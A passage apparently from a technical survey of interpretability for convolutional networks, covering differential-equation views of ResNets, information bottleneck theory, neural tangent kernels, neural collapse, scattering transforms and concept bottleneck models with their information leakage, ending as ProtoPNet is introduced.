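Lu and colleagues also used the idea to design a network. Numerical analysts have methods that use the two latest values instead of one, and LM-ResNet copies them:

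$$u_{n+1} = u_n + f(u_n) - k_n\,(u_n - u_{n-1}),$$

where training sets the number $k_n$ for each block. On CIFAR-10, a 56-layer LM-ResNet had an error of 6.31%, about the same as the 6.37% of a 110-layer ResNet with twice as many parameters. On ImageNet, the 50-layer version reduced the error from 24.7% to 23.8%.

In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) replaced the stack of blocks with the equation itself. In their ODE-Net, a small network computes the rate of change, and a standard solver sets the number of steps for each input. On handwritten digits, the ODE-Net had an error of 0.42% with 0.22 million parameters, against 0.41% for a ResNet with 0.60 million.

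### Do trained ResNets follow a differential equation?

The resemblance between a block and an Euler step doesn't guarantee that a ResNet stays close to the solution of an equation. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, consider *N* blocks whose outputs are each divided by *N*. They prove that the final distance between the network and the continuous path is at most

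$$\frac{e^{\kappa}-1}{2\kappa}\cdot\frac{C_N}{N},$$

where κ limits how strongly a block responds to changes in its input, and $C_N$ is the greatest acceleration along the path. If neighbouring blocks do very different things, $C_N$ can grow as fast as *N*, and adding layers doesn't help.

In one of their examples, each block has a single weight, alternately 1 and −1, and adds the square of that weight divided by *N*. The *N* blocks add 1 in total, because both squares are 1. A continuous version must pass through all the values between −1 and 1, whose squares average 1/3, so it adds only 1/3. The gap of 2/3 remains however deep the network is.

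Sander and colleagues prove that training keeps neighbouring blocks similar if they start out similar and the initial loss is small, but only for blocks without a nonlinearity. In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks* (2021), Cohen, Cont and colleagues trained convolutional ResNets with 8 to 121 residual connections on CIFAR-10. For such networks to approach an ordinary differential equation (ODE) as they get deeper, the blocks' contributions must shrink in proportion to depth, here by a factor of 15. The largest weights in one set of filters shrank by only about a quarter, and those in the other set hardly changed. Differences between neighbouring layers did not disappear either. Cohen and colleagues conclude that these networks approach neither an ODE nor a stochastic differential equation, which adds random noise to the path.

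An ODE-Net can also fail to follow an equation. In *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020) trained such networks with coarse steps and tested them with finer ones. Accuracy fell sharply, even though finer steps follow the true solution more closely. The networks had therefore adapted to the errors of their solver. The problem disappeared when the training steps were small enough.

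Newer theorems need weaker assumptions. *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022) obtained an ordinary differential equation from weights that vary smoothly with depth, whereas ordinary independent random weights, with a different scaling, led to a stochastic one. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, shows that independent random weights can also lead to an ordinary equation if each block's output is scaled by one over the depth. Neighbouring blocks need not resemble each other, because the effects of many small random steps average out. With *L* blocks of *M* units each, the error after a fixed number of training steps is of order

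$$\frac{1}{L} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{LM}}.$$

Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs*, extend the analysis to networks in which the inputs and outputs of the blocks also grow without limit. The blocks are small dense networks, not convolutions. The language model GPT-6 Astra found the argument that removed one of the earlier restrictions.

These results resolve the objection about neighbouring blocks, but they still require contributions that shrink with depth, which Cohen and colleagues did not find in their CNNs. Cohen and colleagues cite evidence that imposing this scaling by design can reduce accuracy, while Chizat cites experiments in which it worked very well for language models. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the differential equation is a useful analogy rather than a description of what the network computes.

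### Does training discard information?

The information bottleneck theory is about what training does to a layer. It uses mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Imagine four equally common photographs, two of birds and two of cars. A layer that responds differently to each photograph carries 2 bits about the input. A layer that responds only to the difference between birds and cars carries 1 bit, which is all the label requires. For an input *X*, a label *Y* and a layer's activations *T*, the theory treats the ideal layer as the one that minimises

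$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y),$$

where β sets how much information about the label is worth.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked both quantities while training a small dense network. Both rose at first as the layers fitted the data. The information about the input then fell during a much longer compression phase. According to *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021), they claimed that this compression is why deep networks do well on new data.

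Saxe and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with ReLUs and found no compression. The original network used tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Researchers estimate the information by sorting activations into bins and counting how many they can tell apart. Suppose a unit receives inputs of 1 and 1.5 from two photographs. Tanh turns these into 0.76 and 0.91, which fall into different bins of width 0.1. If training quadruples the weights, the inputs become 4 and 6, tanh gives more than 0.999 for both, and they share a bin. A ReLU would output 4 and 6, which are easier to tell apart than before. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reports Saxe and colleagues' conclusion that the compression comes from functions that flatten out at both ends, not from training as such.

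According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), defenders of the theory replied that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". Estimation is a problem for both sides. An ordinary network adds no noise, so an activation with unlimited precision can preserve unlimited detail about a continuous input. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that the true mutual information is then infinite, and any finite figure depends on the estimation method.

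Later experiments with ReLUs gave mixed results. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes one study that found compression in a CNN trained on handwritten digits. In another, compression appeared only when training penalised large weights. The link between compression and performance on new data is also in doubt, since *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) cites work showing that networks without nonlinearities can generalise without compressing.

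Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, replace mutual information with a quantity that is easier to measure, the share of the variation in a layer's small input patches that a linear model can reconstruct from the layer's output. In seven of the nine ImageNet-trained CNNs they tested, this share fell from nearly 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, counting only layers with filters wider than one pixel.

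The recoverable share depended strongly on how many independent directions the patches varied in, compared with the number of output channels. Layers with enough channels kept almost everything at any depth. When Spiridonov and colleagues replaced a layer's trained weights with random ones, the effect on recoverability differed between architectures. Much of the loss of detail in real CNNs therefore comes from the shape of their layers, and this experiment doesn't support a general rule that training causes compression.

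### Infinitely wide networks as kernel methods

Another theory simplifies training by letting the number of channels in each layer go to infinity. In a suitably scaled network of this kind, each weight barely moves during training, so a linear approximation around the initial weights $\theta_0$ becomes exact:

$$f(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Only one property of the network then matters for training, the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018:

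$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0).$$

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one image changes the output for another. If only the head of the two-map "bird" network is trained, the logit's gradient consists of the pooled values. For images with pooled values of (1, 0.5) and (1.1, 0.4), the kernel is 1 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.3. Adding 0.1 times the second image's pooled values to the head's weights would therefore raise the first image's logit by 0.13.

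If the initial output is zero, the trained network's prediction is a weighted sum over the training images $x_i$:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, K(x,x_i).$$

*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, 2019) proved that a wide enough trained network matches kernel regression, a much older method that mathematicians understand well. It also gave an efficient way to compute the kernel for convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, the kernel was about 6% less accurate than the corresponding finite CNN, even though the CNN was trained without batch normalisation, a standard training aid.

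*Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) narrowed the gap with several additions, including mirrored training images and a pooling operation that imitates small shifts of the image. The table compares its results with the best CIFAR-10 result that Lu and colleagues list for an ordinary ResNet.

| Classifier | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Convolutional neural tangent kernel | About 78% |
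| Enhanced kernel | 89% |
| AlexNet | 89% |
| ResNet with 110 layers | 93.6% |

The enhanced kernel in the table corresponds to an infinitely wide CNN in which only the last layer is trained. The filters keep their random initial values, so such a network could match AlexNet without learning to detect features such as beaks. However, neuron analysis finds units in trained CNNs that respond to recognisable objects, and a theory in which filters hardly change during training cannot explain how those units arise.

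Widening ordinary networks doesn't remove the difference either. *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) describes an experiment with a VGG-11 at six times its usual width and a ResNet-18 at seven times. Forcing them into the regime where the linear approximation holds left a large gap in test accuracy.

### How features form and where they end up

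More recently, researchers have developed theories of how features change during training. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) proposes that each layer selects the combinations of channels whose simple functions correlate best with the labels. A fixed random transformation then expands these combinations into a richer set of features, from which the next layer selects. Repeating this process turns simple local filters into more selective ones.

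The resulting procedure, Neural LoFi, needs no gradient descent, so one can compare its features with those of an ordinary CNN. The two sets of features were similar early in the CNN's training, which suggests that simple correlations with the labels account for part of what a CNN learns first, though the similarity is weaker evidence about the later stages.

Neural collapse is a regularity that emerges at the other end of training. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). The terminal phase begins when a network classifies all its training images correctly but training continues. Four things then happen to the features that enter the head:

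- Features of images from the same class converge to their class mean.
- The class means move as far apart as possible, at equal distances from their common centre and at equal angles to one another.
- The head's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The head comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest.

For *C* classes, with $\mu_c$ the mean of class *c* and $\mu_G$ the mean of all the class means, the angles satisfy

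$$\cos\big(\mu_c-\mu_G,\;\mu_{c'}-\mu_G\big) = -\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

Two classes point in opposite directions, three are 120° apart, and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet are almost perpendicular. In the two-map network, full collapse would give every training photograph of a bird the same pooled values, whether or not it contains a branch. In networks that compare images with several prototypes per class, collapse also removes the variety the prototypes are supposed to capture.

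Real networks approach this state gradually. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that the signs appear before the terminal phase, and credits the original work with linking that phase to better generalisation and robustness. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) disputes the link to generalisation. In its experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, features of test images did not collapse, and in several settings more collapse on the training images was associated with worse performance on new ones. Neural collapse describes well how a head separates training images, but it doesn't explain why the head succeeds on new ones.

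### Scattering transforms: filters fixed in advance

It is difficult to prove much about filters that come out of training. Scattering transforms avoid this difficulty by using wavelets, small wave-shaped patterns of various sizes and orientations that the designer chooses in advance. *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (2012) builds a network from three operations: convolve with a wavelet, take the absolute value, and repeat. Averaging over a neighbourhood then produces the output. For two layers, this is

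$$Sx = \phi * \big|\,\psi_2 * |\psi_1 * x|\,\big|,$$

where $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ are wavelets, φ does the averaging and ∗ stands for convolution.

Each operation has a clear purpose. A wavelet's responses to a texture might be 3, −3, 3, −3, which average to 0, so the network takes their absolute values before averaging and gets 3. But another texture's responses of 6, 0, 6, 0 also average to 3. The second wavelet distinguishes the two textures by responding to the variation that averaging would hide.

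Mathematicians have proved several properties of this construction. *Stability of the scattering transform for deformations with minimal regularity* (2022) lists two of them. Shifting the image leaves the output unchanged, at least approximately when the averaging covers a limited area. The transform also never increases the distance between two images:

$$\|Sx - Sy\| \le \|x - y\|,$$

so a small amount of noise in the pixels can only cause a small change in the features.

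Another property is stability when the image bends or stretches slightly. The strengths of the spatial frequencies, which a Fourier transform measures, also stay the same when the image shifts, but they lack this stability. If an image shrinks by 1%, a pattern of 100 waves across a given width becomes 101 waves, which is a different frequency. Wavelets that detect fine patterns each respond to a wide band of frequencies, so 100 and 101 waves produce nearly the same response.

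A scattering network needs a trained classifier on top, and the guarantees cover only the features. *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering* (2013) used two layers on photographs of everyday objects and found that a third did not reduce errors. It used average pooling throughout because that guarantees stability. Many trained CNNs use max pooling, and their filters can amplify small changes. The theorems therefore show why alternating convolution, a nonlinearity and averaging is a good way to handle shifts and distortions, but they do not guarantee that ResNet-50 handles them well.

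### From theory to design

Scattering networks and ODE-Nets are new architectures, so they fit awkwardly under a post-hoc heading. Fan and colleagues still discuss ODE-Net under post-hoc theory, but they classify a similar case, a CNN by Kuo and colleagues, as ad-hoc. That network's filters are the main directions of variation in the previous layer's output, computed without backpropagation.

ReduNet, which Chan, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2021, derives almost everything in the network from one objective. The features of all images together should take up as much space as possible, while those of each class should take up little. If *R* is roughly the number of bits needed to record a set of features to a fixed precision, the quantity to maximise is

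$$\Delta R = R(Z) - \sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\, R(Z_j),$$

where *Z* contains the features of all *n* training images and $Z_j$ those of the $n_j$ images in class *j*. Each layer moves the features one step in the direction that increases this quantity fastest. The formula gives the layer's weights directly from the training data, and its update has the form of a residual block. If the designers also require the result not to depend on shifts of the image, the layers become convolutions.

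Every layer of ReduNet has a known purpose, unlike the layers of an ordinary CNN. But a direction that helps separate two classes may not correspond to a beak or anything else people can name, so finding out what the network detected in a photograph requires further analysis.

These networks are ad-hoc because using them means changing the architecture, but the theories behind them can still be post-hoc. How far such cases undermine the division between post-hoc and ad-hoc methods depends on which of its criteria one applies.

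### Is this interpretation?

None of these theories identifies the pixels or units behind a particular decision, so a theorem about infinitely deep ResNets would not tell a doctor why a CNN found a tumour in an X-ray. The theories can also be unfaithful to the network being explained, because a theorem is proved only for networks that meet its assumptions. If a trained CNN doesn't meet them, the proof provides no evidence about that CNN.

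Some questions about networks are general, such as why training works and why its results carry over to new photographs. No number of saliency maps can answer these questions, which fall under Lipton's algorithmic transparency. A theory may also be the only compact account available, if Lillicrap and Kording are right that a trained network has no short description.

It seems reasonable to call this work interpretation of a kind of network, provided that researchers test its assumptions on real networks. They can do this fairly directly, through ordinary post-hoc analysis. Cohen and colleagues checked the differential-equation view by measuring trained weights, and anyone with a network and its training images can measure how far its features have collapsed.

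The neural tangent kernel comes closest to explaining a single decision. Its formula divides a prediction exactly among the training images, and for an infinitely wide network that division faithfully describes how the prediction arose. For an ordinary CNN it is only an approximation, and the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 suggests it misses part of what the CNN has learned.

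## Ad-hoc by training: constraining what the network's features mean

A general theory doesn't show what a particular unit detects. Designers can settle that in advance by restricting what the features may represent, with an extra term in the loss, extra labels or both. The general form is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{interp}},$$

where the first term measures errors on the labels and the second measures how far the features are from the form the designer wants. If λ is zero, the result is an ordinary network. As λ grows, training accepts more classification errors in exchange for more readable features, and eventually the labels hardly matter.

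*Ante-Hoc Methods for Interpretable Deep Models* (Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2025) calls interpretability weak when the readable component affects only training, as a penalty does, and strong when it also helps produce the output, as in a concept bottleneck model.

### One object part per filter

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted each filter near the top of a CNN to respond to one part of one kind of object, such as a cat's head, without anyone having to label the parts. For a feature map of *n* × *n* cells, they define one template for each position μ, with the values

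$$t_{ij} = \tau \cdot \max\!\Big(1 - \beta\,\frac{\|(i,j)-\mu\|_1}{n},\; -1\Big).$$

The distance is the number of steps up, down and sideways, β is 4, and τ is a small positive constant. In a 4 × 4 map, a template is τ at its centre, 0 in the cells directly above, below and beside it, and −τ everywhere else. A separate negative template is −τ in every cell.

To measure how well a map fits a template, one multiplies them cell by cell and adds up the products. A map with a single 6 scores 6τ on the template centred there. A map with a 3 in each of two opposite corners scores at most 3τ − 3τ = 0. The filter loss is the negative of the mutual information between the filter's maps *X* and the templates *T*:

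$$\text{Loss}_f = -I(X;T).$$

The loss is low when every map clearly matches one template. This should be a template with a single peak for images of the filter's own class, and the negative template for all other images, which fits best when the filter doesn't activate. The algorithm assigns each filter to the class whose images activate it most. The network also multiplies each map by the template centred on the map's peak and sets negative results to zero, which removes activity far from the peak.

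Zhang and colleagues tested the filters by counting a match with an object part only if the overlap exceeded 0.2, a stricter cut-off than Network Dissection's 0.04. Across six animal categories, the average share of images in which a filter matched its best part rose from 0.50 to 0.77 for VGG-16 and from 0.35 to 0.65 for AlexNet. The test used the masked maps, so the mask may account for some of the gain. Accuracy fell by up to about three percentage points when a network was trained to recognise one category, but rose when it was trained to tell several apart.

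The templates assume that a part appears once per image. *Towards Fully Interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee, 2021) describes a photograph of two cats in which a filter responded to the chest of only one. Zhang and colleagues did not test ResNets, because their skip connections mix patterns from different filters. The loss trains a filter to respond consistently to one part but doesn't label that part, so someone still has to identify it from the images.

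### Penalising reliance on the wrong pixels

A network can be right for a bad reason, like the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let people mark the pixels of a training image that should not matter, and penalise the gradient there:

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

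Here $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives class *k* for image *n*, $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $A_{nd}$ is 1 if someone has marked pixel *d* as irrelevant. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights.

Suppose that in every training photograph the amount of snow, *s*, equals the strength of some feature of the wolf's face, *w*. A model that computes *w* + *s* and one that computes 2*w* give identical outputs on these photographs, so they fit the labels equally well. The gradient with respect to *s* is 1 in the first model and 0 in the second, so the penalty is smaller for the second model, which ignores snow.

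Ross and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small network without convolutions reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, which is what the same network achieves on ordinary digits.

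Validation accuracy is a poor guide to choosing $\lambda_1$, because the validation images usually contain the same misleading clue. Ross and colleagues recommend making the label term and the gradient term roughly equal in size. With a much larger $\lambda_1$, their network did no better than guessing.

Marking pixels takes time, but in one dataset of tiny artificial images, 50 marked examples (0.2% of the data) were enough to make the network switch to a different rule. If nobody knows which pixels to mark, one can train a network, mark the pixels where its gradients are largest, and train another network to avoid them. Repeating this produces several networks that rely on different evidence, and an expert can choose between them.

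The penalty controls only the output's gradient, so a gradient of zero in the marked region doesn't prove that the network ignores that region. The test on images with random squares is better evidence because it changes the region and checks the network's answer.

### Aligning a layer's axes with concepts

Bau and colleagues found that a random rotation of a layer's units destroyed most of its concept detectors. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, instead search for a rotation that lines the units up with chosen concepts. Their module takes the place of a batch-normalisation layer. It begins by whitening the activations *Z*, which gives every axis the same variance and removes the correlations between axes:

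$$\psi(Z) = W(Z - \mu \mathbf{1}^\top), \qquad W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1},$$

where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. Whitened data remain white after any rotation, so the designers are free to choose one. Using a separate collection of labelled pictures, they look for perpendicular axes $q_j$ of length 1 that maximise

$$\sum_j \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j} q_j^\top\, \psi\big(z_i^{(j)}\big),$$

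where $z_i^{(j)}$ is the activation for the *i*-th of $n_j$ pictures of concept *j*. If "aeroplane" is the only concept and its pictures average (0.6, 0.8) after whitening, the best first axis points in exactly that direction. On the new axes, the pictures average (1, 0).

Training alternates between the class labels and the concepts, updating the rotation every 20 batches. A trained network needs only one more pass through the data, and accuracy on a scene-recognition task changed by less than one percentage point.

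Chen and colleagues divided the similarity between pictures of different concepts by the similarity between pictures of the same concept. In an ordinary ResNet-18 this ratio averaged 0.94, so the layer barely separated the concepts. Adding a loss for classifying the concepts reduced the ratio only to 0.85, whereas concept whitening reduced it to 0.35.

An axis doesn't always represent the concept it is named after, though. When the module replaced an early layer, the pictures with the highest values on the "aeroplane" axis mostly showed white or grey objects against blue, and a photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on that axis than on the "bed" axis. Chen and colleagues reasonably treat this as a discovery about what early layers can represent, but the label alone would mislead a user.

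Whitening also separates concepts that naturally occur together, such as aeroplanes and sky, so Chen and colleagues suggest letting related concepts share a group of correlated axes. Uncorrelated axes can still share information. For example, if one axis takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and another always holds its square, their correlation is zero, yet the first determines the second. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) applied concept whitening to a network for handwritten digits and could still predict each of three concepts from any of the axes.

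### Sparse and monotonic features

Sparsity penalties reduce the number of active features, which leaves less for a person to read. Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, use the loss

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_s L_s + \lambda_c L_c.$$

$L_s$ is the average size of the activations, and $L_c$ is the average correlation between features that a user has already accepted and those still in training. The network learns one layer at a time. After each round, the user looks at what the features respond to. The algorithm then freezes the features that make sense to the user and trains the rest again. The method needs no concept labels, but a layer with 2,048 units would require at least 2,048 judgements.

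A monotonicity constraint guarantees that increasing a feature never lowers the output. Marcos, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, combine sparsity with a limited form of monotonicity in a network that rates how scenic a landscape is. A CNN predicts the probability $a_j$ of each of 102 attributes, and the next layer combines them into groups:

$$z_i = \prod_j a_j^{G_{ij}}.$$

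The weights $G_{ij}$ of a group are non-negative and sum to 1. If a group gives "road" and "trees" a weight of one half each, and their probabilities are 0.81 and 0.64, the group's value is $0.81^{1/2} \times 0.64^{1/2} = 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. If either attribute is absent, the value is 0. This favours groups with few members, since each extra attribute is another that can make the value 0. Raising an attribute's probability never lowers a group's value, but it can lower a landscape's final score, because a group may contribute negatively to that score.

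### Concept bottleneck models

In the landscape network, the image can influence the score only through the attributes. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied this design in general. One part of the model, *g*, predicts concepts from the image, and a head, *f*, predicts the label from the concepts alone:

$$\hat y = f(g(x)).$$

A designer builds a concept bottleneck model by resizing a layer to have one unit per concept and training those units on concept labels. Koh and colleagues used 112 bird attributes for CUB-200 and ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs, for grading arthritis in knee X-rays.

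A user can correct the concepts. For example, a head might compute the "blackbird" logit as three times "yellow beak" plus "black wings", and the "crow" logit as twice "black wings", and be given a photograph of a blackbird whose beak is in shadow.

| | Yellow beak | Black wings | "Blackbird" logit | "Crow" logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's prediction | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| After correcting the beak | 1 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 1.8 |

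The network predicts "crow". A user who can see that the beak is yellow changes the value for "yellow beak" from 0.2 to 1, and the prediction changes to "blackbird". The model therefore passes the strictest test for ad-hoc methods, because changing the explanation changes the prediction. TCAV can estimate whether a concept matters to a trained network, but it provides no unit that a user could overwrite.

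Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training these models. Joint training minimises

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),y\big) + \lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),c_j\big),$$

where $L_Y$ is the error on the label and $L_{C_j}$ the error on concept *j*. As λ approaches zero this becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows without limit it becomes sequential training.

| Training | What the head learns from | Do class labels influence the concept units? | Error on birds |
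|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concepts | No | 24.0% |
| Sequential | Predictions of a finished concept predictor | No | 24.3% |
| Joint | Predictions of a concept predictor still in training | Yes | 19.9% |

On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. The independent model did best once all ten were correct, because its head had learned from true concepts. A joint model with λ = 0.01 became slightly worse when the researchers replaced its predicted concepts with the true values, evidently because its units no longer quite represented the concepts they were named after.

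The bird results are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge. They assigned concepts by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow counts as having them. The simulated user also never made a mistake.

Concept labels are expensive, so some newer versions avoid them. Typically, a language model lists visible properties of each class, and CLIP scores how well every image matches each phrase. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) observes that such models still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks, which suggests that their concepts leave out information the images contain. These models also need concepts that people can put into words and a pretrained model that can recognise them, which may not exist in a specialised field.

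### When a score contains more than its concept

Crows and ravens both have black wings. Suppose a concept unit scores "black wings" at 0.95 for crows and 0.85 for ravens. Both scores are accurate, since they round to 1, but a head can separate the species by checking whether the score exceeds 0.9. The explanation would attribute the answer to black wings, which both species have. If a user set the raven's score to 1 to confirm that its wings are black, the head would answer "crow".

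Researchers call this information leakage. It can occur because the concept loss trains each unit to predict its concept but doesn't penalize it for encoding other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a representation sufficient if it keeps all the information about a concept, and minimal if it keeps no other information.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) trained models with a single concept in the bottleneck. The joint models made far smaller errors than a head that received the concept's true value, so their bottleneck was passing on information other than the concept. Independent and sequential models did about as well as that head, which suggested that joint training caused this.

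Mahinpei and colleagues showed that leakage can occur without joint training. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both labels were "no" for every image, so the labels contained no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second network, trained afterwards on the first network's two scores, still classified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

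The scores contain this information because each is a probability that depends on how far the image lies from the concept's decision boundary. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the scores as a projection of the data that preserves some of its structure. In the digit experiment, the score for "is a 4" closely followed the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

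The problem gets worse when the bottleneck lacks a relevant concept. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the bottleneck had units for only two of them. A network that received the true values of those two concepts scored 0.875, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained bottleneck model scored 0.999, so its two units must also have carried information about the third concept.

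### Measuring leakage

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the soft scores $\hat c$ add about the label *y* once the yes-or-no concepts *c* are known:

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat c, c),$$

where *H* is the remaining uncertainty in bits. With equal numbers of crows and ravens, knowing that the wings are black leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and the soft score removes it, so the leakage is 1 bit.

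*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes leakage about the label from leakage about other concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed scores for both kinds of leakage in four types of model, with one training run each.

| Model | Leakage about the label | Leakage about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM, which represents each concept as a vector | 0.098 | 0.024 |
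| ProbCBM, which represents each concept as a probability distribution | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM, an energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

ECBM has the lowest leakage score, near zero, because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the concepts determine the label.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a more practical test. It ranks the concepts from least to most correlated with the label, then trains one simple classifier on the true values of the first few and another on their predicted scores. If the second classifier performs better, the predicted scores contain information that the concepts do not. The test still needs true concept labels, which concept bottlenecks based on language models were designed to do without.

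### Removing leakage or making it harmless

One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head, which would stop the head from telling crows from ravens by their wings. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that rounding prevents leakage but lowers accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues doubt that it prevents leakage completely, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random boundaries, can together reveal a good deal about an image.

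Other remedies for leakage add another penalty. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) take the information bottleneck, originally a theory of training, and use it as a penalty on the concept layer. Across six families of models and three benchmarks, the penalised versions consistently did better than the originals. But the penalty doesn't target information that helps predict the label, which is what leaks in the crow and raven example, so it may not remove the leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalises leakage about the label directly and found that leakage between concepts fell too. It also notes that a head that is too simple can cause leakage, because the concept units compensate for what the head cannot compute.

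Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. On a version of CUB-200 with only 22 concepts, an independently trained bottleneck reached 47.6% accuracy, while a model with 500 additional unlabelled units reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts almost as well. To keep such a model responsive to corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the label error after every concept is set to its true value.

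He calls leakage benign if the extra units hold the information missing from the concepts, while each concept's own information stays in the unit that a user would correct. As evidence that his model uses concepts normally, he compares the five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of them matched those of the independent model, almost as many as two independent models share. But the comparison leaves out the smaller weights, and hundreds of small contributions can outweigh five large ones. Most of the gain in accuracy presumably comes from the unlabelled units, which no one can interpret.

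Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions for benign leakage and still perform much worse when a user replaces wrong concept values with true ones. They also point out that users rarely check every concept, so a model should improve after a few corrections, not just after all of them.

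A partial correction can do harm even without leakage. In another photograph of a blackbird, for example, the network underestimates both concepts.

| | Yellow beak | Black wings | "Blackbird" logit | "Crow" logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's prediction | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| After correcting the wings | 0.3 | 1 | 1.9 | 2 |
| After correcting both | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The two errors had cancelled out, so correcting only the wings makes a right answer wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga's loss covers only the last row. Verghese and colleagues found that it reduces harm once all the concepts are correct but does not reliably prevent it before then, especially when the concept list is incomplete. They add a "monotonic" penalty whenever one more correction increases the label error. Together, the two losses made harmful corrections much rarer and less severe without reducing concept or label accuracy.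 The goal is to keep the average error from rising, so a correction can still make the answer wrong for an individual photograph.

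## Ad-hoc by architecture: networks that decide through prototypes or readable sums

A training penalty can make features more readable, but the network may still combine them in ways nobody can follow. Some ad-hoc networks therefore route every prediction through a component that a person can read. In a prototype network, this component compares parts of the image with stored examples. Other designs use a sum whose terms correspond to patches, concepts or pixels. A concept bottleneck works on the same principle, but someone has to choose and label its concepts, whereas a prototype network needs only class labels.

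### ProtoPNet, step by step

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet. An earlier design by Li and colleagues compared whole images with prototypes and needed an extra network to turn the prototypes into pictures. That extra network did not produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs. ProtoPNet compares parts of images, and each of its prototypes comes from a patch of a training photograph.

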